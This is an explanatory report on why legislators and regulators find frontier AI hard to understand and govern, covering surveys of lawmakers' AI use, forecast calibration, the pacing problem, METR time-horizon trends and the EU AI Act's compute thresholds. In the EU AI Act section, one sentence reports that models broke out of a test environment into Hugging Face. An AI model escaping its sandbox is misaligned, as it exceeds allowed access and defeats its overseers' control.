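# Why policymakers find frontier AI hard to understand and govern, and whether using it improves their judgement

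## What do policymakers have to judge about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Legislators and regulators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere are writing and enforcing rules for it, but people inside and outside government doubt that these policymakers understand it well enough to do so.

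In September 2026 that doubt became a public dispute in Washington. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had told the news site Axios that they do not use AI or have rarely used it. Critics replied that politicians who do not use AI cannot grasp how rapidly it is changing or what it might unleash. Some of the lawmakers, including Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, answered that they do not need to use AI to write legislation about it.

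The dispute is hard to settle as currently framed because "understanding AI" covers several different abilities, and a person can be good at one and bad at another.

### Models, products and agents

In AI, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by a training algorithm rather than written by a programmer. The weights are the strengths of the connections in a network of simple units. Developers feed text, images and other data through the network, and whenever it gets something wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance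 by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025), which works for that state's legislature, described a language model's task to members as predicting and generating text in response to a prompt.

"Frontier" means only that a model is among the most advanced at a given time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in May, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six months later all three companies had newer flagships on sale, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) from the technical blog TecAdmin. A statute that listed models by name would be out of date before it took effect, so legislators usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act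 and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The AI products that the public uses contain more than a model such as GPT-5. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests or answers.

Two products can also use the same model. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic largely restricts it to organisations that pass a verification programme. If a senator asked Fable for help breaking into a computer network and it refused, the senator would learn something about Anthropic's safeguards but little about what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially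 little about models that companies use only internally.

Policymakers also have to distinguish chatbots from agents. A chatbot answers a question with text, and the person decides what to do about it. Developers make an agent by giving the model tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) and software that lets it repeatedly plan, take a step and check the result. If someone asks for help replacing a broken printer, a chatbot will list some printers, but an agent may order one.

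*Snapshot*, a slide presentation by Allmann, the chief policy analyst of Virginia's legislative technology commission, classes agents as one type of chatbot, alongside assistants and companions. That is a fair description of the interface, since people instruct all of them in ordinary language. But the difference is large for someone writing rules, because a chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only once somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may have sent the money before anyone looks. And as Sexton points out, agent platforms such as OpenAI's Codex are not frontier models themselves, so a law that regulates only models will not cover them.

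### Who decides what

Policymakers have quite different jobs. Legislators vote on statutes, and Congress is still deciding whether to regulate AI at all and whether federal rules should override those of the states. House Republican leaders have backed broad bans on state regulation, while many Democrats and some Republicans who favour states' rights oppose them, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Governors can stop state bills. Fortune (2026) reported that state lawmakers replaced wide-ranging AI bills with narrower ones after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them.

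Staff members turn a politician's general aim into legislative text. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional aides who come to him knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI". A bill needs far more detail than that. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for frontier models in June 2026 that runs to nearly 270 pages. In parliamentary systems, civil servants do more of this work, and a minister decides which proposals the government will put forward.

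Regulators come last and get the most specific questions. The EU's AI Office, a body within the European Commission, can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, but it must do so case by case. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. A sound general understanding is enough for a legislator voting on whether developers should report serious incidents, but an official needs more to judge whether a particular model is dangerous or a particular company's report is complete.

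### Four kinds of knowledge

The first kind is knowledge of how models work. It goes out of date slowly, and a few points matter a lot for policy. Training produces a model's weights and no engineer writes them, so an inspector cannot find a forbidden behaviour in a line of code and delete it. Bengio and colleagues say that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A legislator who pictures an ordinary computer program will tend to ask for things that developers cannot deliver, such as a guarantee that a model will never produce a given output.

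Policymakers also have to judge what the systems can do now, which is hard because their abilities are so uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in the world, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Unlike with a human expert, a system's success at a hard task is not good evidence that it will succeed at an easy one, so a policymaker can learn very little from a single impressive or embarrassing example. Knowledge of what the systems can do also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues published a list of things that most experts agreed AI could not do, such as carrying out a project of several days on its own, but their evidence stops at December 2025 and the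 companies have replaced their leading models more than once since, so the list needs checking before anyone quotes it as current.

A third kind concerns the rate of change, which even someone who understands today's systems can badly misjudge. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They cite an estimate that this length doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, if a bill took two years to pass, agents would by then be able to complete tasks about eleven times as long as when it was drafted.

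Counts of new products are a weaker guide. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reported 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. Such a count gives a small, cheap model the same weight as a flagship.

The fourth kind, knowing which legal instruments would work, has more to do with law and institutions than with computers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) goes through the main candidates:

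- disclosure duties, which make developers publish information about their models
- third-party evaluation, in which outsiders test them
- protection for whistleblowers
- adverse event reporting, which collects cases of actual harm
- thresholds, which settle which companies a rule covers at all

To choose among these, a policymaker needs to know things such as whether an agency has the staff to read what companies file and whether employees will come forward. An experienced committee lawyer who has never used a chatbot may be able to judge this much better than a brilliant machine-learning engineer.

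People do not always say which kind of knowledge they are claiming. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii told the news site NOTUS (*Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*) that she does not often use AI chatbots but knows what the technology is capable of, which is a claim to the second kind. She may be right, since people learn what aircraft can do without flying them, but someone would have to test her knowledge to find out. The same is true of a colleague who says he uses AI every day.

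### Measuring regulatory judgement

Regulatory judgement is the ability to form accurate beliefs about a technology and its risks and to choose rules that fit them. Testing both parts takes at least three different measures.

Factual knowledge is the easiest to test, because a researcher can write questions with known answers and mark the responses. Such questions could ask whether a filter that blocks a request changes the model behind it, or whether the RAISE Act's threshold is based on users or computing. Questions about current capabilities need a dated answer key, because the correct answers can change within months.

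Many of the judgements policymakers have to make are about the future. For these, calibration measures how closely people's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them will happen. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard way of scoring such forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In the simplest modern version, the scorer records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the forecast, and squares the difference, so lower scores are better.

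Suppose a lawmaker gives a 20% chance to some AI capability arriving within a year. It will need a precise description, say a stated success rate on a named test, or people will argue afterwards about whether it arrived. It arrives. Her score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A colleague who said 70% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is much better. Had the capability failed to arrive, she would have scored 0.04 and he 0.49. (Brier himself added up the errors for both outcomes, happening and not happening, which doubles everything: on his scale, from 0 to 2, the first two scores would be 1.28 and 0.18.)

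Politicians often have reasons to sound more alarmed, or more relaxed, than they are. Because the errors are squared, they should expect a worse score if they do. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with false certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". If someone believes the chance is *p* and announces *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and so best, when *f* equals *p*. For example, if she believes the chance is 20%, she can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.41 by announcing 70%.

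One forecast is almost no evidence of a person's judgement. Things with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the lawmaker who scored 0.64 may have been perfectly sensible. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement. In a set of 85 forecasts that Brier gives, it rained only half the times that forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, which shows they were overconfident. A score also needs something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another could do no better than say 30% every day, which would score 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. The comparison matters because saying 30% every day would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

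The last measure, the fit between rule and risk, is the hardest to judge because there is no agreed correct answer to check against. Members of Congress have many different worries about AI. According to an account from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, House members have asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images made from real people's likenesses, AI systems that might deny US forces lethal action, and the energy the technology uses, among other things. No single rule addresses all of these. A threshold on training computation does nothing about fake intimate images, because people can make them with modest models. The Take It Down Act, a federal law that Sexton holds up as an example, makes it a crime to distribute such images but does not regulate the tools used to make them. It would not address a frontier model that could help someone attack a power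 grid.

A researcher could describe a risk to policymakers, ask them to pick or draft a rule, and have assessors check whether the rule covers the people and systems that cause the harm. Assessors can agree fairly easily when a rule clearly fails to do so. They would probably disagree about which rule is best, and their own politics would affect their marks. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) observed that even experts disagreed about what AI regulation should look like.

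A change in how much regulation someone wants does not show whether their judgement has improved. If legislators spend a day with an AI system and come out ten points more favourable to strict rules, they may have corrected a complacent belief, or they may have overreacted to one frightening demonstration. A ten-point shift the other way would be just as ambiguous. Only their answers, their forecasts and the rules they choose could show which had happened.

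Policymakers can also disagree without either side being ignorant. In the same week as the Axios report, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because the United States would "lose our edge to China", while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act immediately to slow things down. They differ partly over what matters most, and testing their knowledge won't settle that. But Johnson's reason is also a prediction about what a moratorium would do, and he could put a probability on it.

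## How much do lawmakers know about AI, and how many use it?

Nobody seems to have published a factual test of what legislators know about AI. Journalists and researchers have mostly asked them instead whether they use it and whether they feel informed about it.

### Members of Congress

In interviews with Otterbein and colleagues at Axios in September 2026, several lawmakers in senior committee posts said they didn't use AI or didn't think they ever had. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked if he uses it. James Risch, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doesn't personally use it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he ever had. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said no and added that she needs a "primer on AI". House Speaker Mike Johnson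 had said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

Wicker, Risch, Pallone and DeLauro are all in their seventies or eighties, but so are some of the keenest users. Bobby Scott, who is 79 and the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, told Axios that he uses AI "every day". Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, uses it "for everything" and couldn't believe that any senator didn't. Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, who is 48, said he sees the summaries that Google puts above its search results but doesn't otherwise use AI.

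The people Axios interviewed were not a random sample. Two dozen people are about 4% of the combined total of 535 voting members of Congress and 50 governors, and we can't calculate the share who don't use AI without knowing how many people the reporters asked. The interviews show that some of the most powerful members of Congress don't use AI, but not whether non-users are a majority or a small minority. One Republican senator told Axios that the number of colleagues who use AI is "not very high", but that is one person's impression.

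A much larger survey five months earlier found almost the opposite. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies, and six in ten said they use AI at least once a day. The share who said AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%) and less likely to say they don't use it in their daily work (5% against 13%).

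The two reports can both be right. Even if every voting member of Congress had answered Penta's questions, about three-quarters of the respondents would have been other people. The published figures don't separate members from staff, so we can learn very little about members from them. Axios also didn't report how Penta found its respondents, which matters because people who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

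Spending records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. In 2025 NOTUS reported, from the House's own statement of disbursements, that 19 members' offices, about 4% of the House, had paid for a ChatGPT subscription in the past year. That is a minimum for ChatGPT use, because the records don't include free accounts. Several members also told NOTUS that they used other companies' chatbots, such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The House has since bought thousands of licences for another product.

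Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who was studying for a master's degree in AI at the time, guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members, or about 6%, were giving AI policy serious attention, MeriTalk reported. He thought the others were serious people who lacked technical backgrounds. Beyer is better placed than most to guess, but this is still a guess. It also doesn't show how many members use AI, since a member could follow the policy closely without ever using a chatbot.

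### State and local officials

In the Gongwer-Werth poll of 2 March 2026, an anonymous survey of Ohio's General Assembly, most respondents said they use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Forty of the assembly's 132 members responded. If all forty answered the question about use, at least 21 legislators use AI in their work, or about one in six of the whole assembly, but the true share could be far higher. Even if the forty had been a random sample, a result near one half would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

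The breakdown by party is even less reliable. Axios reported that 40% of Republicans thought the states should regulate AI, 28% chose the federal government, 8% chose nobody, and 24% were undecided. Among Democrats, 73% chose the federal government, 7% chose the states, and 20% were undecided. Those percentages fit exactly with 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, in which case the 8% is two people and the 7% is one. Groups that small can't support strong conclusions, though the number of undecided legislators is interesting given that most of those surveyed use AI.

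In April 2024 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an organisation that serves legislators and their staff, reported that legislative staff from at least eight states said they were using AI tools. That could mean as few as one user per state. NCSL's later figures are more useful because they measure the share of staff using AI. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, reports that NCSL found 20% of legislative staff used AI in 2024 and 44% in 2025. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) gives the same percentages. Neither gives the number of respondents.

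Will Clark of NCSL thinks the real number is probably higher than 44%, since the survey counted only people "willing to admit that they're using this". That is plausible, but the figure would also be pushed up if staff with no interest in AI tend to ignore surveys about it. The doubling is probably more trustworthy than either percentage, if similar people answered both times.

The most careful survey of American officials is by now a historical baseline. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, used random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. They got 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. The officials rated their agreement with a statement that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions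 about AI in their position. Taking both years together, 52% felt inadequately informed and 30% felt adequately informed. (Elsewhere in the paper the first figure is 54%.)

Hatz and colleagues did not include this question in their statistical tests for change between the years, but they judged that the new attention to AI after ChatGPT had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared. Most officials had little reason to prepare, as 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

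Their support for regulation, however, clearly rose. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI went from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect specific areas such as jobs, surveillance or the economy by 2050. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative did rise, from 35% to 55%. General unease may have influenced officials more than any specific belief about harm, though the survey wasn't designed to test that.

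Different people answered each year, so the figures can't show that any individual changed their mind. The researchers also warn against applying the results to state or federal policymakers. The officials were thinking about the AI of 2022 and 2023, and someone who felt adequately informed about the first version of ChatGPT might not feel that way about an agent that can spend a town's money.

### Parliaments outside the United States

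In May 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 members of Britain's House of Commons. According to the results in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, while only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. YouGov made the sample representative of the House at the time, but the general election of July 2024 replaced about half the members. More recent evidence on use is anecdotal. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, the Labour MP Mike Reader says many of his colleagues use tools like ChatGPT every day, and another Labour MP, Charlotte Nichols, says she has avoided AI entirely in her work.

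There seems to be no published survey of members of the European Parliament, or of the EU's national parliaments, on what they know about AI or how often they use it. The closest source is the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the conference of EU-affairs committees in the EU's parliaments, which includes answers from 36 parliaments and chambers, responding as institutions, about AI training. Eighteen had trained only staff, seven had trained both staff and members, five were planning to start, and six had done nothing. So about one in five had trained any lawmakers, and the report does not measure whether those lawmakers learned anything.

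Researchers can also look for AI use in the documents lawmakers produce, without surveying anyone. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from before the end of the 2020–21 session, when almost nobody in politics had access to a chatbot. They used language models to summarise each text and write a new one from the summary. They then trained a program on these pairs to tell human writing from machine writing, and ran it on texts from 2021 to April 2026.

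Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reported that 243 of about 4,200 British texts had AI-assisted content, and none of the 243 disclosed the use of AI. The share with such content rose from 3.5% at the start of the period to 15% in 2026. In Sweden, at least 10% of the texts from 2025–26 contained an AI-generated paragraph.

Some of that initial 3.5% may be false alarms, since ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. Holyrood describes the British texts as motions by MPs, but Suvanto and colleagues used written statements from Hansard, the official record, which ministers normally issue and civil servants usually draft. The British figure is therefore better evidence about government departments than about ordinary MPs. The Swedish texts are members' motions, though the program can't show whether the member or an assistant used the chatbot. Nobody disclosed using a chatbot,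 which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that rely on people to admit it.

### Which tools legislatures allow

Official permission to use AI has widened quickly in Congress. In 2023 the Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 it set up a framework with a separate tier for tools that may handle official Senate data. It approved the first three tools for that tier, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, on 9 March 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reported that the Senate's chief information officer told aides that day they could use them. The approval memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT,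 and Copilot for Use*, gives every Senate employee free access to Copilot and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

The House's first AI guidance came out of a private meeting in 2024 with about 150 chiefs of staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Copilot was still banned in Congress when The Stack's *British MPs are preparing to test Microsoft's Copilot AI* reported on a British trial planned for the end of 2024. In 2025 NOTUS listed ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Pro among the few commercial AI tools that the House permitted. That summer the House reversed its position on Copilot and bought 6,000 licences, which offices could sign up for from January 2026. By that August, about half the licences were in use, and the House had approved Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Senate had approved all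 of these except Claude.

House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' personal information into a chatbot, make deepfakes with it, use it for personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to the reporters said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or its criteria for approving them, so outsiders can't easily check the rules.

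The House's version of Copilot also refuses political requests, such as criticising a party, so an aide who has used no other chatbot might wrongly conclude that chatbots can't write attack ads.

McNally reports that staff use of AI in state legislatures more than doubled in a year, while the share of legislative offices with a formal policy on its use only rose from 20% to 23.5%. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the AI features built into lawmakers' and staff's work devices because its IT department couldn't guarantee that their data would be safe, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). But members and staff were already drafting with public chatbots, so the Parliament is also building its own platform with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, according to The Next Web's *The European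 Parliament is building its own AI*.

### Why use and confidence are weak measures of knowledge

Many people can't say whether they use AI because they don't know what counts, so two people with the same habits could truthfully give a pollster different answers. In 2025 Senator Susan Collins told NOTUS that the closest she came was her iPhone suggesting words, and that she didn't know whether that was AI. A year later she told Axios that AI "pops up on my phone occasionally". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said he didn't think he used it, apart from the AI answer that appears when he searches Google.

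Politicians may also understate their use of AI if their voters are turning against it, or exaggerate it if they want to seem modern. Even a truthful yes can describe very different kinds of use. Senator Cory Booker told NOTUS that he uses chatbots as an alternative to Google search, which he could do several times a day for years without seeing an AI agent at work.

Asking people how well informed they feel has a different weakness, because each person chooses their own standard. A town councillor might feel adequately informed because the only decision she can imagine is whether to buy some software, while a colleague might feel uninformed because he has read enough to realise how much he doesn't know. DeLauro's request for a primer is arguably a better sign of judgement than a confident claim to know what AI can do, but it would count as inadequate preparation in a survey like the one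 of local officials. The British poll didn't test whether the 23% of MPs who felt they understood AI's implications knew any more than the rest.

It would not be hard to test what lawmakers know about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public, asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and classed people as having high knowledge only if they got all three right. These questions are quite easy, and a senator could answer them just from reading the newspapers. But even a test this basic would measure lawmakers' knowledge more directly than any of the polls about AI use.

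The number of members who use AI is also an incomplete measure of Congress's experience with it, because staff do most of the work. Senator Josh Hawley told NOTUS that neither he nor his staff use AI. Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana doesn't use it either, but his press secretary, Sydney Broome, told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the Inquirer, that Claude saves her three or four hours a week. A survey of members would count both Hawley and Fields as non-users, even though Fields's office has daily experience with a frontier company's product.

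How much staff experience with AI helps a member depends on which staff have it and whether they share what they learn. A staffer who uses a chatbot to find reporters' phone numbers may have no role in the office's position on an AI bill. If the aide who drafts the bill uses the tools and tells the member when a provision wouldn't work, that aide's experience could matter more than the member's own use of AI. The member still has to decide which aide, expert or lobbyist to believe.

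Some state legislatures have hardly any staff to rely on, so it makes sense to ask the members themselves what they know about AI and whether they use it. South Dakota has about 60 legislative staff for 105 lawmakers. Representative Kent Roe, one of those lawmakers, told The Economist that he runs first drafts of his bills through Grok himself.

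## Why does AI change faster than the law?

Even a lawmaker who understood frontier AI perfectly when she introduced a bill would be voting on a somewhat different technology by the time it passed. Technologies tend to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern them, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The term predates ChatGPT. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) applied it to nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and computing in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*.

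### Acting too early and acting too late

Their book makes two separate claims, that new technologies are arriving faster and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. The writer Larry Downes had drawn a starker contrast in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". A 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, which quotes him, gives three causes: advances in computing build on one another, people get used to new tools quickly and expect better ones, and government has grown dysfunctional. The last of these could harm a country badly even if its technology hardly changed.

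Careless drafting can also make a law go out of date. Marchant and colleagues give the example of the US Congress tying clean-air duties to a particular ozone standard without allowing for the standard to change. The problem was foreseeable, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen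 the smog or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the smog, but cars are hard to change because whole cities depend on them.

The Technology Liberation Front post treats this as more or less the same as the pacing problem, but a faster legislature would solve only the pacing problem. Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not have known in 1908 what to put in it. AI has also very quickly become hard to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, so a government that banned them would be taking something away from many of its own voters.

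Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy (1996) pointed out a problem with this in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and if we can't predict anything about a technology, we can't tell how much is worth spending. Croy thought that with most technologies, people can predict some of the effects before it is too late to act. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908, because they had seen eighty years of cars.

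History is also less gloomy than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that regulators tolerated millions of polluting cars before they began to clean them up, but they did catch up, and that civil aviation has become extraordinarily safe. The article warns, however, that catching up only counts as success if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible. It also warns that regulators have found it hardest to manage technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which describes a general-purpose model well.

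AI policymakers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, but a bad law can become entrenched too, once companies have spent money complying with it and officials have built careers on enforcing it.

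### Measuring the gap

The best-known attempt to measure how fast AI is changing comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, it fits a curve that relates how long a task takes the professionals to the model's chance of completing it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

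METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. Progress looks faster if the series starts later. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to final vote. At the seven-month pace, the horizon doubles about 3.4 times in that period, which gives the factor of eleven mentioned earlier. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times and grows by a factor of 64. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows by a factor of nearly 300.

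None of these figures is reliable enough to treat as a forecast. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed its testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the two-year growth factor from about 100 to nearly 300. It may be safer to look at past growth. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or roughly 30-fold every two years. METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so even these numbers aren't final.

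The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more had a measured human time in January, and METR estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in task lengths could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would set a model back by half a doubling, or two to four months. If only the newest models need the cut, the trend would also be a little slower than it looks.

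Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the best model had a one-hour horizon when a legislator started drafting a bill, and that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours after 16 months. If the vote came two years after drafting began, METR's current tasks couldn't reliably measure how much the horizon had grown in the last eight months.

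A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't make a model 64 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks are tidy ones that a computer can mark, and the model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR has seen no sign of the trend slowing, but Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

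The trend still gives legislators a fairly clear reason not to base rules on what AI can't yet do. A bill might exempt coding agents from a security rule because they can't finish a job that takes a person eight hours. If the best agents have a one-hour horizon when the exemption is written, that horizon has to double three times to reach eight hours, which takes 21 months at the slow pace and 12 at the fast one. Either way, the exemption is out of date before the vote. A duty to report serious incidents wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the agents can do.

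### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the longest experience of writing an AI law while the technology changed. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and placed heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or lend money to. This made sense for a program that only ranks job applications. But a general-purpose model can rank job applications, write malware and plan a holiday, and its developer may not have had any of these uses in mind.

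| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes rules for general-purpose models | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties | 63 |
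| December 2027 | The first high-risk duties begin, 16 months late | 79 |

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and that the EU's other two lawmaking bodies, the Council and the Parliament, proposed adding them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. That position already had a section on general-purpose AI, so its drafters must have seen the gap before the public had heard of ChatGPT. The common account that ChatGPT caught politicians out is therefore only partly right. The Parliament's tougher rules followed in June 2023.

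Some parts of the resulting rules age well and others age badly. The definition of a general-purpose model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It doesn't mention chatbots or any particular design, so it should still work if developers replace today's methods with new ones. But it leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exception seemed harmless when people worried mostly about products on sale, but less so after OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

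The computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations has become outdated faster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown 64-fold in the three years after negotiators agreed on the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that GPT-4 and similar models already exceeded it. One group of researchers has recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, but at the same rate, training runs would grow tenfold in only about 20 months.

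The threshold can also miss dangerous models. It counts only the computing power used in training, but Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get large improvements by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Some specialised models also need relatively little computing power to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

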